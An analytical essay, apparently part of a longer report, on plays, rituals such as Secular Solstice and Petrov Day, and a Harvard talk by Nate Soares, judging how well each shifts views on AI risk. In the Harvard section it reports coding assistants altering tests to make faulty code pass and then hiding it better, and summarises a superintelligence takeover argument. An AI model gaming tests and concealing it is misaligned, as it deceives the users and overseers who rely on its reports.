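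*Doomers* opened in New York at the end of January 2025, in small venues including a Manhattan art gallery. A San Francisco run was due in March, and a London production opened in September. Monaghan (2025), in *Doomers records our AI angst*, found it most interesting as a record of the odd culture inside AI companies, where people look down on alcohol, take ketamine and have all their food delivered. Monaghan also recognised the standard arguments of the AI debate, such as whether it is worth Western companies stopping if Russia and China carry on, and how to weigh a chance of total doom against a chance of total emancipation. Weiss found theatre an odd medium for concepts like superintelligence and the new plays sometimes awkward, but thought they humanised the subject.

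One objection to that praise is that the audience of *Doomers* sees two rooms of people arguing, and could easily conclude that AI risk comes down to who is in charge. If Seth were humbler and the board better organised, the play would have no conflict, but researchers still would not know how to make sure that a system more capable than its makers does what they intend. Drama needs characters who want things and get in each other's way, and Gasda told Kulp that his job was to show the human side, including the hunger and insecurity, of people who half believe they don't have one. *How do you stage extinction?* (Love, 2025) describes the same difficulty with climate change. Theatre usually shows people talking to each other indoors, and the climate crisis is too big for anyone to see more than fragments of it.

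The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. Whether a company finishes its safety tests before it releases a product depends on executives, directors and investors, so an audience that has watched such people squabble has learned something relevant to whether companies can regulate themselves. The comedy teaches much less about how likely a technical failure is, and may even mislead people about it. Some of the doomsday scenarios came from a conversation Gasda had with AI insiders at a party, and in one of them aliens guard the planet and stop the nuclear missiles. A newcomer cannot tell which of the characters' fears serious researchers share.

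Gasda told AFP that he wanted people who never think about AI to start. He also expected much of the audience to come from the technology community, which often attends his plays. If so, many viewers already knew the story and had an opinion about who was right. Reaching insiders could still matter if they are decision-makers, as Reagan was when he watched *The Day After*. Gasda had heard that somebody sent Altman the script, and guessed that an assistant had received it.

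### AI: Save Our Souls: an ending made from the audience's answers

Igor Labutin, a machine learning researcher and composer, created the musical *AI: Save Our Souls* to teach the public about AI safety. He wrote the script and songs in six months, and Victoria Klipova directed. They staged it six times at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2025. The Fringe's listing, *AI*, gives a length of 45 minutes and a ticket price of £12. In its plot summary, a lovesick programmer called Steve agrees to help a friend create an AI, which starts as a funny toy and becomes a weapon in the wrong hands.

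Before each performance, audience members answered a few questions online about who they were, how they felt about AI and what future they would choose. The company worked the answers into the show, so the last scene changed from night to night. In a funding appeal on Manifund, a website where projects ask for charitable grants, the company calls this finale "personalized propaganda". It is meant to help people understand AI's persuasive power better than a lecture would, by using their own answers to persuade them. This is a good idea for a demonstration, and closer to the real danger than anything in *Doomers*, because the audience experiences the technique as well as a story about it.

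The reviews give reason to doubt that the idea came across. In *AI*, a review for the website North West End UK, Lang (2025) gave the show four stars out of five and enjoyed its jokes and dancers, but called its commentary on AI "quite surface level". The Wee Review's *AI* gave it two stars. That critic found the show incoherent but thought it built towards a well-observed point about the dangers of letting AI determine political dialogue. Both reviewers had trouble hearing the songs because the singers had no microphones. The funding appeal mentions only the four-star review. It quotes Lang's remark that the show "accomplishes everything it could" but omits the rest of the sentence, where Lang adds that it might not contribute anything new to the conversation about AI.

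Labutin paid for almost all of the Edinburgh run with about £25,000 of his own savings, or roughly £4,200 a performance. The company spent £430 on marketing and sold just over half the tickets. It then asked for £89,330 to develop a full-length version and perform it three times in 2026, each time with a discussion led by AI researchers. That is nearly £29,800 a performance, about seven times the Edinburgh figure. If 300 people came to each one, the cost would be about £99 a person before ticket sales.

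The average is so high because £58,310 of the budget would go on preparing the show, however many times it ran. Each further performance would cost £10,340. A run of ten would bring the average down to about £16,200, so staging a new production only three times makes each performance expensive.

The company planned to perform in the cities with the most AI companies, policymakers and universities, and to advertise to AI safety organisations and computer science departments. This makes sense for the project's stated aim of reaching people with influence over AI, but it is a poor way to reach the general public, which is another stated aim.

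The Manifund page still showed no grant in May 2026, and it is unclear whether any of the three performances took place. The plan included audience surveys and follow-up interviews at the end of the year.

The outcome data for these plays are very limited so far. *Project Amelia* has optional surveys and interviews from a minority of its visitors. *AI: Save Our Souls* has ticket sales, a handful of compliments and two reviews that disagree. *Doomers* has only its press coverage. None of the three has published a pre/post survey or a comparison with a control group, and nobody has traced a policy to any of them. The Edinburgh company unintentionally came close to running a pre/post survey, since it asked people how they felt about AI before the performance and could have asked them again as they left.

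### Experiments with theatre audiences

Researchers have done better studies of plays on other subjects. The psychologists Steve Rathje, Leor Hackel and Jamil Zaki surveyed 1,622 people who went to one of three American plays, and summarised the results in *Why theater makes us better people. Bring it back* (Los Angeles Times, 2021). *Skeleton Crew* is about car workers in Detroit at the start of the 2008 financial crisis, *Sweat* is about factory workers in Pennsylvania, and *Wolf Play* is about a lesbian couple trying to adopt a child.

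The researchers alternated nights, handing out the questionnaire before the play on one and after it on the next. Everyone in the study had chosen to see the same play, so self-selection cannot explain a difference between the two groups. Each person answered only once, so nobody could adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. The method's main weakness is that audiences may differ from night to night, which matters less as the number of nights grows. An early report already covered more than 700 people at 28 performances (Rathje, Hackel and Zaki, 2019, *Can Theatre Change Minds?*). One of the three experiments was a replication for which the researchers had registered their predictions in advance (Rathje, 2020, *Attending Live Theatre Improves Empathy, Changes Attitudes, and Leads to Pro-Social Behavior*).

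People who answered after the play expressed more empathy for the groups it portrayed than people who answered before it. Their views on related political issues, such as inequality and racism, also differed. Participants could donate some of their payment for taking part to charity, and those who had seen the play gave 11% more. The researchers call these effects small.

The donations are the most convincing result, because people are less likely to give away money just to be polite to a researcher. But people gave more whether or not the charity was related to the play, which looks more like a passing generous mood than a change of mind about factory closures. Dolan (2021), in *Live theatre can boost empathy and pro-social behavior, according to new research*, reports that longer-term effects remained a question for future research, and that Rathje did not yet know whether live theatre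 does more than film or fiction. People who felt more absorbed in the play also showed more empathy and gave more. Since each person answered only once, we can't tell whether absorption made them kinder or kinder people are more easily absorbed.

School trips allow a stricter test because researchers can choose at random which pupils go. Across five such experiments, pupils who saw a play were more tolerant and better at seeing other people's points of view than those who did not.

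A play about AI would not necessarily have the same effect. These experiments show that theatre can make audiences care about a particular group of people. A play about someone who has lost a job to AI, or about a patient whom a hospital's software has misdiagnosed, could work in the same way, but a play about existential risk has no such group to portray. The characters in *Doomers* are the executives and directors of an AI company, so if Rathje and colleagues' result carried over, Gasda's audiences would leave with more sympathy for them.

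### What climate art changed

Climate change is a closer match for AI risk, since both are large, gradual and hard to picture. In *Pollution Pods*, an installation by the artist Michael Pinsky, visitors walked through five connected domes that used harmless substances to imitate the air of Trondheim, London, New Delhi, Beijing and São Paulo. A visit took five to 15 minutes. Sommer, Swim and colleagues (2019) questioned 1,867 visitors in Trondheim and London and 795 people nearby who had not been inside. Visitors stated, both before going in and after coming out, how strongly they intended to act on climate change and pollution.

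On a scale from −3 to +3, the average intention rose from 2.62 to 2.69, an effect of 0.07 SD. It had little room to rise further. Before they entered, visitors were already 0.22 SD keener to act than the comparison group of non-visitors, a difference about three times as large as the change during the visit. Sommer and colleagues suggest that seeing the domes may have influenced people before they answered the first questions, but self-selection is at least as likely an explanation.

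To test whether anyone would act, the researchers gave people in Trondheim a code for a website where they could calculate their carbon footprint and record what they did to reduce it. Nearly all of the 1,016 visitors had just said that they meant to act, but only 24 signed up, compared with 4 of the 415 people in the comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant. The website worked only in a browser and took considerable effort to use, so visitors may have acted without recording it.

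The location affected who came. In London, where the domes stood in the courtyard of an arts centre, 79% of visitors had a university degree, compared with 46% in a public park in Trondheim. The Trondheim visitors also had less experience with art and, before they went in, were a little less determined to act. The Public Theater took *Sweat* on a free tour of 18 Midwestern cities, whereas tickets for *Project Amelia* cost $50 to $70. To reach people who aren't already interested, the makers of an AI play could stage it in a public park or take it on a free tour.

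*Influencing pro-environmental behaviors through visual arts* (Gbeve, Francoeur and colleagues, 2025) reviews eight studies, including one of *Pollution Pods* and others of films, murals and festivals. All the art forms affected people's environmental attitudes or awareness to some degree, but none had a direct and significant effect on behaviour. In one study of a film in which climate change has ruined the planet by 2055, the share of viewers who felt motivated to do something rose from 90.2% to 95.8%, but had fallen to 90.4% after 10 to 14 weeks. Even so, 60% of those who replied credited the film with at least one thing they were now doing or doing more of.

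Another study in the review suggests that reminders can help an effect last. After students watched a documentary about protecting the sea, some received reminders, such as a fridge magnet with a list of things to do or access to a Facebook group. Six to eight weeks later, these students had maintained or slightly improved habits such as recycling and choosing sustainable fish, while the habits of students who had only seen the film had declined. Fewer than half of the 182 students answered the last survey, so the finding is tentative, but it fits the research on fear appeals, which work better when they include something people can do. A theatre could give audiences the dates of a public consultation on AI along with the programme.

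### Courtroom shows

Some shows ask the audience for a decision, which brings them closer to a deliberative format. In *The Jury Experience*, an hour-long courtroom drama listed at Monmouth University's theatre in New Jersey, the audience is the jury in a case about a driverless car that killed someone. People hear testimony, examine evidence and steer the story by voting on their phones, and at the end they decide the verdict. Legislators also have to answer the central question of who should be liable when an automated system kills someone. The case also avoids much of the personalities problem, because a jury has to weigh what the car did and who was responsible for it.

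Everything Immersive's listing *GAWD v. The People* describes a September 2026 show at the Lightroom in London in which an AI judge tries humanity and decides whether it deserves another chance. Three audience members can testify in humanity's defence against AI-generated witnesses. The proceedings are live and unscripted, so the audience sees what current systems can do.

A theatre jury still lacks most of what makes deliberation work. Its members are whoever bought a ticket. A playwright chooses the evidence for suspense as well as balance. An hour leaves jurors little time to argue with one another, which is the main thing a real jury does. But the audience of *The Jury Experience* already votes by phone, so the producers could take one vote on the verdict before the testimony and another after it, and measure at every performance how far the evidence shifted opinion and in which direction.

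## Communal ritual: Secular Solstice and Petrov Day

Secular Solstice, a midwinter evening of songs and speeches, and Petrov Day, a candlelit ceremony in September, are two rituals that deal with AI risk. Both come from the Rationalist community, a movement devoted to clearer reasoning that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and the website LessWrong. Part of the AI safety field grew out of the same community. Unlike a theatre audience, which usually meets only once, people at a ritual often know one another already, and many come back the next year to sing the same songs.

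### How Secular Solstice grew

Raymond Arnold, a web developer and former Catholic, held the first Secular Solstice in a New York flat in December 2011. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* describes Arnold and 19 friends crammed among oil lamps, plasma balls and lightsabers. Werbos recalls in *Solstice, Then And Now* that Arnold wanted something like his family's holiday celebrations that also matched what he now believed about the world.

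About 50 people came the next year and 150 the year after, according to the holiday's website, Secular Solstice. By 2016 organisers in Berkeley, California, expected 300 (Bay Area Solstice, *2016 Bay Area Winter Solstice*, 2016), and in December 2025 nearly 500 people filled a theatre there. Other groups now hold Solstices in places including Kansas, Russia and New Zealand. Arnold once hoped it would become a mainstream holiday for atheists and sceptics, but acknowledges that it has largely stayed a Rationalist one.

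Most Solstices follow the same emotional course. They start cheerfully, with songs about human inventions. Then the mood turns sombre, and people put out the candles until only one is left. Someone tells a personal story about hardship and finds reasons to keep trying. Finally, the group relights the candles and sings about the future. Werbos says that each year since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, many members have thought the end of the world looked more likely, and that the programme now has more pieces about finding meaning in limited time.

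### The 2025 event in Berkeley

Arnold had left most of the planning to others for years, but the speed of AI development made him want to run the 2025 event himself. A few days beforehand, he explained in *Future Proofing Solstice* that he wanted people to try "actually looking at human extinction in nearmode". Near mode is Rationalist slang, derived from construal level theory, for thinking about something as concrete and close at hand. Arnold had worried since 2022 that Solstice couldn't do this in a psychologically healthy way. He saw two honest options: announce that the event would not look closely at whether humanity would survive, or find a way for 500 people to face the question that would be healthy even if the answer was no. He tried the second.

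One reader doubted that a healthy way existed, just as no car accident is healthy for the body. Another replied that besieged cities and encircled armies have often had to carry on when most of their people were likely to die, and that some coped better than others.

The evening of 6 December opened with Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", which the audience sang with a live band. "Bring the Light", one of many songs that Arnold and others have written for Solstices, came next. A 28-person choir also performed, and community members gave speeches between the songs. Arnold told the story of how the carol "Do You Hear What I Hear?" came out of the Cold War, and another speaker talked about cryogenically preserving a friend who had died.

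The chandeliers dimmed a little with each sombre item. When the theatre was dark, Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and whispered, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He said this might be the last Solstice. A song called "The Last Lifeboat" followed.

After that the songs became more defiant and the lights gradually rose. People switched on the strings of fairy lights that organisers had handed out in the lobby. About two hours in, Robert Miles, who makes popular YouTube videos about AI safety, read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about the threat of nuclear war. Miles hoped that when AI came, people would be teaching, singing, playing with children and calling their elected representatives. Several people then described how they lived in a world that might be doomed. One of them, Yudkowsky, called going insane because the world is ending "a skill issue".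 The evening finished with "Five Thousand Years", Arnold's song about a day when humans travel beyond the Earth and perhaps outlive it.

### How people took it

In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025), Arnold estimated that fewer than a quarter of the audience shared his pessimism. He wanted to let people grieve in advance, so that a vague fear would have less power over them, and to offer several ways of living with the possibility that he was right. He did not aim to convert them, and he thought organisers should not use the evening's "somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape people's beliefs. That worry is sensible if closeness makes people more open to the mood of the room, as Miller and Rice suggest it might.

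He took considerable care over this. He held three rehearsals, invited people who he thought might dislike the theme, and was still rewriting a speech with one of them shortly before the doors opened. He told the audience they could step outside during the dark part. He planned a chat around a firepit for afterwards, and later offered refunds to anyone who left feeling worse.

The feedback form particularly invited answers from people who had felt alienated or left halfway through. Arnold told Religion News Service that a small minority had felt "alienated" or "annoyed", while plenty of others found the event moving or even healing. His summary didn't include numbers or a response rate.

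Some people left halfway because the event seemed too despairing. This is a weakness of the light-dark-light structure, since anyone who leaves during the dark part misses the songs and speeches that were supposed to help. Others stayed to the end and found that these didn't help enough. One attendee had come away from the 2024 Solstice feeling defiant and ready to do their part, but left this one angry and sad. The middle hour had brought back grief they thought they had dealt with, and the hopeful ending seemed weakly argued by comparison. The attendee was still glad that Arnold had tried it. Critics of *The Day After* had predicted much the same reaction to a frightening film that offered no remedy, though the evidence here is one person's account.

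Another person stayed away because it seemed unhealthy for the community's biggest holiday to dwell on pessimism and for people to gain status by being sad in front of everyone. Arnold thought this was worth worrying about. He thinks Rationalists' pessimistic predictions are roughly accurate, but admits that pessimism harmed them during the Covid pandemic, when many groups rightly locked down early but were still living under very cautious rules a year later.

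Arnold's main regret about the programme was that nobody spoke in the closing section to say that they simply weren't working on existential risk, which he regards as a legitimate choice. A few people considered speaking but felt the mood of the event wasn't right for them. The mood therefore put off the people best placed to show newcomers that they could disagree and still belong.

Arnold never meant the theme to become annual. In his post, he called a yearly event about extinction "a bad mistake", and he told Religion News Service that such an event had been important to do once but would not be healthy to repeat. Different organisers already give each year a different emphasis. The 2024 Solstice, for example, was more about the daily lives of people who don't expect to shape the future.

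The Bay Area's next big gathering was more cheerful. *Bay Summer Solstice 2026* (2026) invited people to spend a June day at a park on the shore, ending with a march to the sea, with singing and drumming, to watch the sunset. *Secular Solstice Roundup 2026* (Screwtape, 2026) initially listed winter events in New York on 19 December and in Boston on 2 January. Its description of a typical ceremony mentions disease, hunger, cold and "worse dangers" that result from science, but not AI.

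### The Petrov Day ceremony

On 26 September 1983, eight weeks before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, the Soviet Union's early warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had his staff check the system, and they found no faults. Procedure required him to report an attack to his superiors, who might have launched a nuclear strike in return. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would not start from a single base and that a computer could mistake many things for a missile. He correctly reported a false alarm.

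Since about 2014, small groups have marked the anniversary with a ceremony written by Jim Babcock. LessWrong's *Petrov Day*, an illustrated online edition, states that the ceremony aims to "make catastrophic and existential risk emotionally salient" through history, with good and bad examples of how people have handled such risks. It is "aimed at those who already know what catastrophic and existential risk is" and who believe, at least in the abstract, that preventing it matters, so it is not meant to persuade sceptics.

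The Petrov Day ceremony takes place around a dining table, with everyone within reach of the candles. Participants take turns reading aloud. They light the first candle for the invention of fire, and someone points out the nearest fire extinguisher. They light a second candle from the first for language, and later add candles for writing, science, industry and computers. When the readings reach the Black Death, someone blows out the candle for science to mark the setback, and the participants have to relight it from the others.

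Meanwhile, the participants build a stack of papers. Each writes down the name of the oldest family member they can identify, and later something surprising they learned in the past week. The stack comes to represent civilisation and its knowledge.

Someone holds the industry candle over the papers twice. The first time is for Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet submarine officer who, according to the readings, refused to launch a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The second time is for Petrov, with the flame so close that a twitch could set the papers alight. The reader asks the others what they would have done, and they all watch the flame and hold their breath until the candle is put back in its holder.

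In Babcock's ceremony, one of the participants has to keep their own hand steady over the names of everybody's ancestors, whereas in a play about Petrov an actor would make the decision. The danger is small but real, which may be why Arnold writes in *The Illustrated Petrov Day Ceremony* that the ceremony feels more like a real holiday to him than his own Solstice did in its first years.

The readings about AI come near the end. They include a prediction from the 1960s that a machine smarter than any person would design even better machines, and the 2023 statement in which leading AI researchers and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Recent editions add research on AI models that misbehaved in experiments. Someone holds the computer candle near two unlit candles, which represent a good and a bad future, and lights neither. The participants finish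 by blessing each invention and promising to remember what it made possible.

The script is less one-sided than this outline suggests. It includes the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions would starve in the following decades, as a reminder that forecasts of disaster can fail. It also covers the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Examples like this show people preventing a catastrophe together, which *The Day After* did not. But the ceremony's most dramatic moments are about two officers who happened to be on duty, and most people will never be in that position.

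An organiser from Boston also pointed out that the script's account of the Arkhipov incident is inaccurate and that it names the wrong peace prize for Petrov. Participants had apparently been reading these errors aloud for years.

### The button games

In 2019 the LessWrong team turned Petrov Day into an online game. They sent selected users launch codes that could take down the site's front page for the day. The aim was for nobody to enter a code, and in 2019 nobody did. In 2020 a user entered one after receiving a message from someone posing as an administrator, and the page went down.

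The next year LessWrong played with the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The organisers emailed codes to 100 users of each site, who could use them to take down the other site's home page. *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021), by the LessWrong organiser Ruby, records that both sites stayed up. This is limited evidence of the players' restraint, because many of the 200 may not have opened the email. The software counted only 70 of the EA Forum's recipients and 30 of LessWrong's as having opened it, though it would have missed some readers who block images.

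Several recipients objected that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part. They had no way to refuse, because ignoring the email looked like supporting the ritual, and pressing the button could damage their reputation. The invitation was also easy to misread. One recipient thought it looked like an invitation to a murder mystery party and joked about it on Twitter. People concerned for her then warned her privately that pressing the button might cost her job opportunities.

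Other critics said the game taught the wrong lesson. People admire Petrov because he broke the rules when obeying them was safer for him. In the game, all the social pressure was against pressing the button, so the players who left it alone were doing what the community expected. One commenter wrote that the game showed people who "fall in line and do what they are told". A participant in *How would you run the Petrov Day game* said that if people hold back because they fear the consequences for themselves, the community learns little about whether it can trust them.

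Ruby accepted much of this, agreeing that the team had designed a ritual for the whole community without consulting it and had repeated mistakes that people had pointed out the year before. Ruby apologised to anyone the invitation had put at risk. Neither site went down, but Ruby thought the event had failed because the organisers had not found 200 people who wanted to take part. The EA Forum's organiser also apologised, and said that any future activity should let people choose whether to join.

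Ruby conceded less on obedience. Ruby argued that the core of Petrov's act was not doing the destructive thing when he could have, and that the holiday should also honour leaders who backed away from war in other crises. A critic replied that by this standard every leader of a nuclear power since 1945 deserves a holiday, and that Petrov was special because he did not know whether the alarm was real and faced punishment for his choice. I think the critic has the stronger argument, since the game reproduced neither the uncertainty nor the risk of punishment.

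Ruby also defended the seriousness of the game, arguing that members might one day face choices like Petrov's about AI or biotechnology. Losing LessWrong for a day was also a real cost, which Ruby put at $2,700 or more by dividing the site's yearly running costs by 365. A reader put it at about $300 because only the front page would go down. Someone else proposed paying $500 to the first person to press the button and giving $2,000 to a good cause if nobody did. This would at least have given the players a selfish reason to do the wrong thing, as Petrov had.

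The games continued, and the 2024 version was an elaborate role-play with elements of deception. In 2025 the team dropped the button and published the illustrated ceremony instead, mainly because another game would have felt feeble unless it was even more elaborate. That September a teacher on an AI safety course ran a version with two teams, real attacks and false alarms. One team attacked and beat the other, which had held its fire as Petrov did.

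### What research on ritual has found

Neither ritual seems to have a published study with a comparison group, so the evidence must come from other gatherings. Much of it concerns synchrony, or moving or singing in time with one another. In *Synchrony and Cooperation* (2009), the psychologists Scott Wiltermuth and Chip Heath had 30 people walk around a campus in groups of three, some groups in step and others normally. Each person then chose a number from one to seven without consulting the others. Everyone earned more when the group's lowest number was high, but anyone who chose above it lost money, so choosing a high number meant relying on the others to cooperate. People who had walked in step chose higher numbers. In further experiments, people who sang or moved in time to music also cooperated more.

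These results may be less reliable than they appear. Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022), in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, found that most such studies did not properly guard against experimenters influencing the results, and that several replications with better controls had failed. They also asked people who had not moved in time with anyone to predict the effects of doing so. The predictions closely matched the published findings, which suggests that participants in the original studies may have felt closer to one another because they expected to.

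One study of group singing outside the laboratory comes close to the scale of a Solstice. In *Singing and Social Bonding* (2016), Weinstein and colleagues questioned members of a community choir before and after 90 minutes of singing, sometimes in groups of 20 to 80 and sometimes in a combined choir of 232. The singers felt more connected and were in a better mood afterwards. Closeness rose more in the large choir, where many people were strangers, although the small groups felt closer both before and after. A Solstice audience also spends much of the evening listening to speeches, some of them harrowing, so its mood may not improve in the same way.

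Religious belief does not appear to be necessary for a ritual to bond people. *United on Sunday* (Charles and colleagues, 2021) compared Christian services with those of the Sunday Assembly, a secular congregation that meets for songs and talks. Social bonding increased by similar amounts in both. The people whose mood improved most also tended to bond most, which counts slightly against rituals designed to make the audience cry.

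The largest relevant study of later behaviour is *Prosocial Correlates of Transformative Experiences at Secular Multi-Day Mass Gatherings* (Yudkin and colleagues, 2022), which covered events such as the Burning Man festival in Nevada. The researchers surveyed 600 people before they attended, 1,217 during the events, 1,866 in the four weeks afterwards and 710 after six months. Many felt that the experience had changed them, and still felt this six months later. The range of people and other beings they felt moral concern for grew with each day they spent there. Their generosity was high throughout but did not increase. People chose to go to these festivals and stayed for days, so the study can't show that a three-hour Solstice in a Berkeley theatre would change anyone's conduct.

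Bonding can also make people more compliant. In *Synchrony and Destructive Obedience* (2012), Wiltermuth found that people who had walked in step with an experimenter put more woodlice into what they believed was a killing device when the experimenter asked them to. If that result holds up, it is a problem for Petrov Day rituals, which honour a man for refusing to comply.

### Who the rituals are for

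Both rituals mainly sustain a community that already takes AI risk seriously. Babcock says so openly in the Petrov Day ceremony. Solstice is less exclusive, and *Berkeley Solstice Weekend* advertised tickets for the 2025 event to anyone, at a suggested $35. But one attendee, Amanda Luce, had worried beforehand that the theme would exclude newcomers, and afterwards wrote approvingly that the service had been "for the AI Doomers".

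A few outsiders do come, usually through friends. *Merry Sciencemas* is by someone who would not call themselves a Rationalist and went in 2024 because a friend invited them. *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* is by a churchgoing Christian who works at an AI safety office, went because several people wanted to hear a Christian's opinion, and disagreed with the story the event told about humanity. One reply to it argued that a Solstice with more humility and acceptance, and less striving and heroism, would go against one of the event's core purposes. *Little Echo* (2025), an attendee's essay, urges people who dislike the culture to watch the recording and sing along, which takes three hours. An outsider is more likely to learn about the event from a news report, and will then hear about AI risk as the belief of an unusual group in Berkeley.

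The case that these rituals isolate the community starts with their resemblance to religion. Epstein argues in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that the technology industry's fixation on AI has produced its own moral codes and threats of damnation. Arnold intended the resemblance, and it is not a fault in itself, but it becomes a problem when people who disagree feel they have to keep quiet or stay at home. Some speakers dropped out of the 2025 programme, which is a mild example of this; the warnings about job prospects in 2021 were more serious. A community that sings about its probable extinction every winter could also become more certain of it without learning anything new, though Arnold's decision not to repeat the theme reduces that risk.

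The argument that the rituals help people act depends on who attends. The 2025 guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AI safety non-profits. These people don't need to be told that AI might be dangerous, but they may need friends who help them keep working on a frightening problem for years. Research on group singing gives some reason to think that an evening like this strengthens those friendships. Some of them could also face a situation like Petrov's, with a worrying test result while their colleagues and employer press them to release a product. In Babcock's ceremony, people are asked to imagine resisting that kind of pressure, whereas the button game rewarded them for giving in to it.

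## A public talk at Harvard, surveyed before and after

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares told about 180 people in a Harvard lecture hall that AI companies were on course to build something that would kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The talk was open to the public, unlike a Petrov Day dinner, and used no ritual or theatre. The host, the physicist Greg Kestin, asked the audience the same questions before and after the talk, and few events about AI risk have produced such before-and-after figures.

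### The argument of the book

The talk was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out its reasoning. An automatic process shapes an AI model's behaviour, rather than developers designing it piece by piece. The process adjusts billions of numbers until the model gives good answers, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in a new situation. Training can reward only outward behaviour, so the model may end up pursuing something that merely accompanied good behaviour during training. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and people then invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains none.

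Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system far more capable than people would use the world's resources for its own strange goals. It could do so without hating anyone, just as people who clear a forest for its land rarely hate the orangutans. Humanity would lose to it without being able to predict its moves, as any human does against the best chess programs. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want the world to stop before anyone builds such a system.

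### The hour at the Science Center

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), he began by asking the audience to imagine mad scientists who breed very intelligent razor crabs and plan to put them in charge of factories and weapons. People might laugh at first, he said, but they should worry before the crabs start winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as AI models already had. He also described coding assistants that alter the tests when told to fix a faulty program. When users complain, the assistants apologise, but sometimes they alter the tests again and hide it better.

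Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, and so may understand human goals and values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

Kestin designed the conversation to be two-sided, but nobody on stage was there to argue that Soares was wrong. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, put two speakers on each side of the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience agreed beforehand, and *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against the motion. The audience was different and AI was much weaker then, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, an audience that hears committed opponents may not move the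 way the Harvard audience did.

### What changed

The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if AI companies went largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges on their phones. Of the 180 or so who attended, 129 answered before the talk and 113 after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses the 89 who answered both times.

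Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The paper reports this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because a median taken from ranges can only move by a whole range at a time. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

Even the mean is rough, because the analysis uses the middle of each range that people chose. Someone who privately puts the risk at 39% before the talk and 41% after it would choose 20–40% and then 40–60%, and the analysis would record a rise from 30% to 50%. Someone who goes from 41% to 59% would be recorded as unchanged.

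How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The one person who had heard nothing at all also moved up.

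The audience also rated their agreement with the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement started at 93%, which left little room for an increase, and rose to 96%, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The survey had no question about whether the risk felt closer, so it measured changes in opinion but not in psychological distance.

### What the odds of 3,734 to 1 mean

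Kestin and Soares express the strength of their main result as a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. For example, all nine people with a little familiarity who changed their answers went up. If people who change were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. If people who change always went up, the chance would be 1, so the data are 512 times as likely under the second hypothesis.

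For the whole audience, the second hypothesis is that each person who changes has a 29 in 35 chance of going up, because that was the share who did:

(29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 ÷ (1/2)^35 ≈ 3,734

This ratio is slightly generous because it uses the share that fits the data best. Giving equal weight to every share from 0 to 100% lowers it to about 590 to 1, which is still strong evidence that the upward movement was more than luck. But the calculation only considers which way the answers moved, so it can't show whether the 29 people who moved up had changed their minds or were being polite.

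The audience was also unusual. The event notice, Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), included the claim that the race for superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction". Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 agreed with the statement about a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed on the same statement in 2024. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

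Half the audience is missing from the analysis, and people who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second form. For the missing answers to cancel out the result, 23 of the 91 missing people would have had to lower their estimates while none raised them. That is one in four, whereas only one in 15 of those who answered twice lowered theirs. The true effect could be smaller than the measured one, but the missing answers are unlikely to account for all of it.

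Pressure to please the speaker is harder to dismiss, even though the poll was anonymous. There was no control group. The most useful one would be a second audience, chosen at random from the same applicants, that heard an equally good speaker argue the opposite. If that audience's estimates fell by six points, people were probably moving toward the view of whichever speaker they heard.

There was no follow-up either. The organisers collected no names or addresses, so they could not ask the same people again in the summer.

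The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper. Soares's institute campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has an obvious interest in showing that its arguments work. In the paper's favour, it took its main questions from earlier surveys and discloses most of these weaknesses. An outside team should still run the next survey.

### Learning or persuasion?

Someone who raises their estimate has learned something if they understood a good reason for it and would have lowered it had the reasons pointed the other way. They have only been persuaded if a confident speaker with a vivid story would have moved them regardless. Kestin and Soares lean towards learning, noting that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, which they describe as consistent with belief updating. But persuasion can also raise both estimates and confidence,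 so this pattern doesn't show which occurred.

Newcomers changed their views the most, which fits both explanations. They had the most to learn, and the experts had presumably taken the argument into account years ago. But newcomers are also the least likely to know the standard replies to it. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, after only an hour on a question that specialists disagree about.

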